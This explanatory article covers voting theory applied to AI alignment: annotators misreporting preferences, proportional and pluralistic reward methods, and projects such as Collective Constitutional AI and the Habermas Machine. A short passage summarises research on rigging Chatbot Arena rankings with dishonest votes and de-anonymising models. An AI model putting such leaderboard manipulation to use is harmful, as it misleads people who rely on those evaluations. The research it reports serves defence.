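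The result doesn't cover a chatbot that picks its highest-scoring response from many. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a false vote for B over A only makes the model choose B over A more often. In chatbot training, it also raises B's score relative to C's, so the two Borda voters at the start of this section gain by misreporting, even though they always choose what they prefer when they are honest. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, their false ballots raise the probability of B from 35 to 64 per cent and lower that of C, their last choice, from 62 to 35 per cent.

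### The cost on real preferences

In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable average utility. This happens when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss on four sets of real choices, giving each person an equal chance of being the dictator:

| Choices | Utility lost | Average majority margin |
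|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a runaway car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

A margin of 0.66 means 83 per cent of people are on the majority side of an average query, and 0.41 means about 70 per cent. The loss is smaller where people agree more, which fits a bound the paper proves. At high choice precision, random dictatorship also distributed utility most evenly of the methods compared.

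These estimates depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which the researchers inferred from the consistency of their choices. For the runaway car, this model of individual preferences correctly predicted only 60 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. Its predicted probabilities were worse on average than giving each option 50 per cent, with a log loss of 1.005 against 0.693. The 41.8 per cent figure is therefore the least reliable. The food data came from only 19 people. Allowing a curved relationship between a feature and utility clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, where ignoring the curvature lowered average utility by about 1 per cent.

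In the data on language model responses, which came from 2,387 annotators, maximising average utility, reward training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a method that sets a minimum utility for each person and then maximises the average, giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Everyone reached the chosen minimum, but the average fell, mainly because satisfying a few people's preferences meant large losses for others. A variant accepts a larger loss for one person if everyone else gains enough.

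Such minimums can bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because anyone who appears badly off gets more weight. MaxMin-RLHF, which has a similar aim, can be manipulated for this reason. Somebody also has to choose the minimums and each person's chance of being the dictator. In reward training, developers already make the second choice implicitly through whom they hire to label and how much each person labels. If they record who gave each label, they can at least change those weights later.

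### What people have done

These papers prove what annotators could gain by misreporting their preferences, but don't measure how often real annotators do it. Their motives probably vary a good deal. A contractor paid by the task may not care how the model behaves, while a user who rates a chatbot they rely on, or a group with a political cause, may care a lot. A developer also has to tell strategic labels from careless ones, because the two call for different remedies.

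Public leaderboards give voters a clearer target. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and companies benefit commercially from a high rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that, in experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, adding a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. Even votes between two other models could help, because the leaderboard calculates all the scores together. Borda voters exploit the same weakness when they help B against C by changing where they rank A.

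*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes if the site has no bot protection or other defences. The researchers could also identify the model behind an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, so anonymity alone is a weak safeguard. They worked with the Arena's developers to put defences in place. Both sets of experiments were simulations, and neither shows that anyone had rigged the live leaderboard.

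A developer can also game a leaderboard without any dishonest votes. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Meta topped the Arena in 2025 with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. A strategyproof voting rule wouldn't have prevented this, since every voter may have been honest. The organisers would have had to check that people were voting on the released model.

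## Must everyone get the same answer?

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and disagree about every request. The same 60 always want one kind of answer, and the other 40 always want another. Over many requests, each group gets its way this often:

| Method | The 60 | The 40 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, Borda or a maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| A lottery in proportion to numbers | 60% | 40% | 52% |
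| Doing the best for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate model for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three rules in the first row agree because there are only two answers, and one of them has a majority. Without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's answer, whether the majority is 90 per cent or 50.1 per cent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny change in how many people prefer each answer can therefore reverse the result.

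A proportional lottery makes sense only if the same people keep losing under majority rule. If users split 60 to 40 on every request, but the minority changed at random, majority rule would satisfy each person about 60 per cent of the time. The lottery would lower that to about 52 per cent for everyone.

### Choosing several winners

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the lottery by giving more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that pick a small, fixed number of winners, which the chatbot could list as bullet points in a single response.

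The basic fairness axiom for such rules is justified representation. Suppose $n$ voters each approve some of the candidates, and $k$ candidates win. A group of $n/k$ voters is large enough to deserve one of the $k$ places. If all members of such a group approve the same candidate, the axiom requires the winners to include a candidate that at least one member approves.

Suppose 100 people are choosing five statements about whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The axiom then says that any 20 people who agree deserve a statement. Sixty people approve every statement in favour of the ban, and 40 approve every statement against it. Picking the five statements with the most approvals gives five in favour, which violates the axiom. Four in favour and one against would satisfy it, although 40 per cent of the people would then get only 20 per cent of the statements.

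*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a stricter axiom, balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching people to statements so that each statement represents an equal number of people, here 20. Under that matching, no group of 20 or more may all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their own statement below it. With four statements in favour and one against, 20 opponents of the ban must be matched with a statement they reject, so the list fails. Only a list with three in favour and two against passes.

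The number of statements determines how large a minority must be to have a claim to one. A group of 15 is too small to claim one of five statements but large enough to claim one of ten.

### Writing the statements as well as choosing them

Fish and colleagues don't limit the candidates to statements that somebody has already written. Their method uses a language model for two tasks, predicting how a person would rate a new statement and writing a statement that a given number of people would rate highly. It then builds the list one statement at a time:

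1. Find the statement that $n/k$ of the remaining people would rate highest, judging it by the least satisfied of them.
2. Add it to the list and remove the $n/k$ people who like it most.
3. Repeat until the list has $k$ statements.

If the language model did both tasks perfectly, the method would guarantee balanced justified representation. Suppose a large enough group all rated some missing statement at 5 or more but their own statements below 5. When the method removed the first member of this group, the whole group was still available, so it could have picked the missing statement. It must therefore have picked a statement that everyone removed in that round rated at 5 or more, which contradicts that member's rating of less than 5.

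Real language models are less reliable. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, so a clustering algorithm replaced it for that part. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 felt their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from all the survey answers, the figure was 78.

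The matching inflates both lists' scores, because the researchers chose it after seeing the ratings to give the highest average. The gap between 84 and 78 is also small for a sample of this size. A more direct test was to look for groups whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had 5 people for the new method's list and 9 for GPT-4o's, and a violation would have needed 20.

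In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two ten-word statements, one for each opinion, satisfy ordinary justified representation but make the opinions look equally common. With a limit of 100 words, balanced justified representation gives the nine people's opinion 90 words.

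They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the language model makes more mistakes. If its predicted ratings are off by at most one point and its statements are otherwise ideal, a large group can miss out by at most two points, which is the best any method can guarantee.

Boehmer and colleagues tested this version on three sets of drug reviews and one set of proposals for improving an American city. They checked each list against a sample of other statements, and 5 to 19 per cent of those statements revealed a violation, compared with 13 to 65 per cent when GPT-4o wrote the list in one step. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, so it is uncertain whether the reviewers themselves would have agreed.

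### A share of the answers for each group

Many requests call for one answer, so a chatbot that represents people's views proportionally would have to vary its answer between conversations. Random dictatorship would do this by giving each response as often as people rank it first, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares.

Kim and colleagues found a way to set an upper limit on these shares. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each of its rivals. The share of people who rank it first therefore can't be larger than its worst win rate, which is the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. Their method gives each response a probability in proportion to this limit:

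$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}, \qquad u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

With two responses and a 60 to 40 split, the probabilities are exactly 60 and 40 per cent. On the 23 ballots used earlier, they are only approximately proportional:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Worst win rate | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Probability | 28% | 38% | 34% |

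Each response gets a probability of at least $1/\sum_z u(z)$ times its share of first-place rankings, which here is 79 per cent of that share. The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can always guarantee more than $2/M$ of that share.

Unlike random dictatorship, the method can pick a compromise that nobody ranks first. In the earlier example, where 100 annotators have different favourites but the same second choice, it picks the second choice about half the time, because 99 of them prefer it to any given favourite.

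Paraphrases can give an answer too much weight. If an equally good copy of B is added to the 23 ballots, B's worst win rate stays at 48 per cent and the copy's is the same. Their combined probability is then 55 per cent, up from 38 per cent for B alone. A developer would have to merge such copies first, as with ordinary reward training.

Proportionality is also incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which would give all the probability to the 60 people's answer. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually moves the method from proportional shares towards minimax, a Condorcet-consistent rule.

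Proportional shares made recommendations less popular overall in a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of comparisons, compared with 60 per cent for the proportional method's recommendations. But RLHF never recommended some people's favourites, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share on average.

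The gains were smaller when they trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on comparisons made by GPT-4.1. When the simulated users wanted different styles of answer, the worst-represented group got 50 per cent of its fair share, compared with 38 per cent under DPO. When the users wanted different levels of expertise, it got 14 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under DPO.

### Several reward models

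Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the 60 and the 40, two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough.

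If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points, no matter how large the population is.

In practice, nobody can observe an annotator's complete preferences, so the researchers train one reward model on the recorded vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and adjust all the weights after each step. They tried this on four datasets with reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Two to four models together matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one response in each pair could. Adding models beyond about six brought little further improvement.

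The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary reward models, which can predict a 60 per cent chance that someone prefers a response. But it does describe what happens when training pushes a chatbot to give only the highest-scoring answer. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on each reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the resulting chatbots would differ.

A proportional set of reward models may include one that represents an extreme view. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers, the models that disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. But this test can't distinguish a dangerous view from an unpopular one. In a population that splits 90 to 10 on every prompt, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator nine times as often as the majority's does. If a developer removed every model that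 disagreed more than five times as often as the best one, the set would no longer represent the minority.

### Protecting the worst-off group

An earlier method, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), sorts annotators into a preset number of groups according to their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains one chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, regardless of how many people are in that group.

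One of their experiments showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with conflicting preferences. The reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one dataset, the MaxMin chatbot beat the original model 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on data split ten to one scored 55 and 45 per cent. However, the MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on evenly divided data, so the fair comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split. That model's chatbot scored 56 and 52 per cent, which makes the gain from MaxMin smaller.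 The test also used only 50 prompts and relied on GPT-4 to judge the answers.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that when the worst-off group is rare in the data, which is when it most needs protection, a chatbot trained with MaxMin-RLHF performs worse than one trained on the groups' true rewards. The paper proposes learning features that the groups share. MaxMin-RLHF is also open to manipulation, as the earlier example with humour and detail showed.

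*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues that averaging preferences during reward learning puts minorities at a disadvantage, and recommends preserving differences in preferences at that stage. The study used controlled data and fixed groups, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in deployed chatbots.

A more basic objection to MaxMin-RLHF is that the worst-off group may be tiny. If 99 people want one answer and one person wants the opposite equally strongly, the method gives each answer half the time. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If there are three kinds of annotator but only two groups, at least one group has to average over people who disagree. Justified representation avoids both problems because it protects any large enough set of people who agree, and nobody has to define the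 groups in advance.

### A model for each person

The last row of the opening table is the simplest case for personalised models. If the 60 and the 40 each have their own chatbot, everyone gets the answer they want. Mishra recommended group-specific models for a similar reason. Other researchers have worked on adapting models to individuals, including Joel Jang and colleagues in 2023 and Sriyash Poddar and colleagues in 2024. Jang and colleagues proposed merging the parameters of separately trained models. Halpern and colleagues suggest matching each user with one of a few ready-made models, a more limited form of personalisation that they think would suit personal assistants.

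Personalisation is hard to do well. One person provides few judgments, and people who share an age, background or ideology may still disagree sharply. Telling an ordinary chatbot to adopt a point of view is easier, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that its answers are often inconsistent or stereotyped.

The main objection to personalisation is that it could do harm even when it works. Halpern and colleagues, citing *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023), warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, which is one reason they prefer a small number of reward models. They don't measure the effect, and it probably varies a lot by subject. A chatbot that learns somebody's taste in jokes is unlikely to do much harm, but one that always takes their side in politics may keep them from hearing the best arguments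 against their views.

On political questions, a proportional list of statements seems better than a lottery or a personal model. Everyone sees the same list, so people can discuss it and complain if it is biased, and each side sees the other's view. Halpern and colleagues would often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal on highly contested subjects, though they acknowledge that a neutral answer can hide bias in its framing of the question.

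### When one answer has to hold for everyone

Proportional answers are a mistake on questions of fact. If 40 per cent of annotators give the wrong year for a treaty, a chatbot shouldn't give that year in 40 per cent of conversations or list it as an alternative view.

Lotteries and personalised models are also unsuitable for safety rules. Suppose 3 per cent of annotators think a chatbot should explain how to make a certain poison. A proportional lottery would give the instructions in response to 3 per cent of requests, and someone who asked 50 times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting them. Personalised models would be worse, since a poisoner could choose a permissive one. Counting how many users get the answer they want leaves out the victim, who may never have used the chatbot.

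A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing the safety rules first and then dividing the permitted answers proportionally. People will still disagree about how far the fixed rules should extend. The case for a single answer is much stronger for refusing to discuss poisons, which protects other people, than for refusing to tell a crude joke, which mostly affects the person who asked.

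## Where have explicit voting rules shaped an AI system?

Developers rarely say which voting rule their training applies. But between 2017 and 2025, five projects openly collected people's preferences to decide how an AI system should behave, and four of them chose a formal rule for counting the votes. Each project also had to decide who could vote and what they could vote on.

### Self-driving cars and donated food

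In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) designed a system that decides what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and it can't avoid killing someone. The voters were about 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that presents such dilemmas. They made 18 million choices between pairs of outcomes, about 14 each.

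The researchers used these choices to model each voter's preferences, then combined the individual models into one model of the population. When a dilemma arises, the system uses the combined model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule at this last stage hardly matters. Their combined model gives each outcome a typical utility plus independent random variation, as in the Luce model. The outcome with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first under every monotonic rule that treats voters alike and outcomes alike. These rules include plurality, Borda, Copeland and minimax, but not instant runoff, which isn't monotonic.

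The proof compares two outcomes, A and B, where A has the higher typical utility. Under the model, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Suppose a rule elects B but not A. If the two are swapped on every ballot, a rule that treats outcomes alike must elect A but not B. But on balance the swap has only moved B up and A down, so a monotonic rule must still elect B and not A. Both can't be true, so B can't win unless A does too.

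The theorem depends on the combined model, which can't represent a majority cycle like the one in the dispute over the joke. Merging everyone's preferences into one set of typical utilities settles most of the disagreement before the vote.

The researchers also wanted the system to be consistent across dilemmas. If some outcomes become unavailable but at least one winner remains, the remaining winners should still be the only winners. Borda and Copeland have this property under the combined model but not in general. On the 23 ballots used earlier, for example, removing A changes the Borda winner from C to B.

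*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors built 23 models of their own priorities. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and some also wrote explicit scoring rules. For every new donation, each model ranks the eligible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

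Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is fairly simple and copes well with errors in the estimated preferences. They also mention that it satisfies monotonicity and reinforcement. They don't discuss clones, which could matter here. The models rank recipients by features such as poverty rate and travel time, so two similar pantries on the same street would be next to each other on nearly every ballot, and adding the second could lift the first above a rival.

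The system also violates anonymity, which Borda normally satisfies. All but one participant thought votes should be weighted by role. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Three employees shared the staff's votes and six donors shared the donors', so each employee had about eight times the influence of each donor.

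Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Voting system | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | not stated |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% | not stated |

Random choice spread donations even more equally than the voting system did, so much of the gain in equality probably came from considering every eligible recipient, whereas dispatchers tended to choose organisations they had recently used. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' preferences had an effect, because random choice and the dispatchers both roughly followed the poverty rates of the recipients as a whole. All the groups wanted to favour poorer areas, so a different voting rule might well have had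 the same effect.

### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part using Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, leaving 275 statements.

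The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements. An algorithm divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, with about two thirds in the larger group. Each statement $s$ then got a score called group-aware consensus,

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies together the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with it. The purpose was to protect smaller groups from the "tyranny of the majority".

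For example, suppose 86 per cent of each group agrees with statement A, while 95 per cent of the larger group and 68 per cent of the smaller group agree with statement B. Overall, 86 per cent of participants agree with each statement. But A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.65, so only A would have passed the cut-off of 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. Every principle adopted did have majority support, but the cut-off also required at least 72 per cent of each group to agree. A stronger version of the objection is that the score protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as a group. If 10 per cent of each group strongly opposes a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes. The score rewards consensus, unlike the proportional lists of generative social choice, which give a large enough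 minority a statement of its own.

Huang and colleagues justify the score on the grounds that it protects smaller groups, but they don't assess it against the standard voting axioms. The score treats participants alike before the algorithm groups them, and if everyone who agrees with one statement also agrees with another, the second scores at least as high. But it violates a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the order of two statements depends on how participants are grouped, which depends on their votes on all the other statements.

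The score can also violate reinforcement, even if the groups stay the same. Suppose that in two equally large batches of votes, 70 per cent of each group agrees with statement X. In one batch, 95 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second agree with statement Y, and in the other batch those two figures are swapped. X wins in each batch by 0.49 to 0.475. When the batches are combined, about 73 per cent of each group agrees with Y, and Y wins by 0.53 to 0.49.

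The researchers merged similar statements, or clones, by hand so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. They kept enough statements to cover 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3 per cent against 72.4) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, but that difference was barely statistically significant.

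Nobody measured how closely the model followed the principles, which is the largest reason for caution. Bias against disabled people fell comparatively sharply, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility, but this is indirect evidence. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. The public also voted only on which principles to include. Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when two of them favoured different responses.

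### Choosing a statement for a small group

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, uses a voting rule to choose its output. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. It works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
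2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.

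Tessler and colleagues use the Schulze method. They say they chose it for its clone independence, which prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote, as paraphrases can under plurality.

The Schulze method is also Condorcet consistent and monotonic, but it violates participation and reinforcement. Those failures seem to matter less here because each group votes separately and nobody needs to merge the results. In step 3, however, the method's guarantees apply only to the predicted rankings, which may be wrong.

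In a comparison across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and could earn a bonus. The machine's statements were longer, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

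This comparison doesn't show how much the Schulze method contributed, because the machine could draft many statements and select one, while each mediator wrote only one. To isolate the voting rule's effect, the researchers would have to apply several rules to the same drafts and ask the groups which winning statement they preferred.

### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should respond to sensitive prompts. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. On average, participants' rankings agreed with the reasoning model's about 80 per cent of the time. They differed mainly on political content, sexual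 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI doesn't name a voting rule for combining the rankings. In one of its two procedures, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. This resembles Kemeny's rule, except that the rankings have to follow from a written document. In the other procedure, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes.

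Neither procedure's result was binding. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, taking into account safety policy and risks that participants might not have considered, such as mass manipulation. Because the reviewers could reject a change that every participant wanted, the process as a whole doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. There are good reasons for such a veto, but it makes the survey more like a consultation than an election.

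### Who votes, on what, and how the votes count

The projects differ as much in whom and what they admitted as in how they counted:

| Project | Who could vote | Where the options came from | What settled the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine system | Visitors to a website | Dilemmas built from a fixed set of features | Any monotonic rule that treats voters and outcomes alike |
| WeBuildAI | Volunteers from four groups | The charity's list of recipients | Weighted Borda, then a dispatcher |
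| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults familiar with generative AI | Participants and researchers, after moderation | Group-aware consensus, then rewording by researchers |
| Habermas Machine | Members of each discussion group | A language model | The Schulze method |
| OpenAI's survey | People who could read English | OpenAI | Internal review |

The results suggest that which options people voted on mattered more than how their votes were counted. The clearest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, where participants preferred the revised statement to the original winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, groups also ranked revised statements higher when the system had been given their critiques than when it hadn't. The voting rule was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better options.

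In the constitution project, the principle about accessibility could win only because someone had proposed it. Moderators also removed about three quarters of the proposals, while the consensus score removed only about half of the rest. Many of those the moderators removed were duplicates or nonsense, but others had real content. For example, the researchers excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because a constitution can't give a model that ability.

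Leaving people out of the vote can matter just as much. The people who ate the food from 412 Food Rescue had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them. No voting rule could have corrected the result if those staff misjudged what their clients needed.

But this evidence is one-sided, because none of the projects' main experiments compared two counting rules on the same real ballots. Participants in the constitution project also agreed on most statements, so the choice of rule could make less difference. The median statement split them about as much as an 87-to-13 vote would. The choice of rule is likely to matter more on divisive questions, and OpenAI left disagreement among its participants to future research.

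None of the five projects trained a deployed chatbot under a formal voting rule chosen as an alternative to Borda. The constitution project came closest, but its model was built for a research comparison. Training on majority labels also departs from Borda, but Halpern and colleagues report that developers do it to remove noise. Laboratories or governments may have used other rules without publishing them, since developers don't have to disclose how they combine labels.

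Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymised votes, so other researchers could measure the effect of the counting rule. They could select 95 ideas by overall approval instead of group-aware consensus, see which principles change, and train a third model on the resulting principles.
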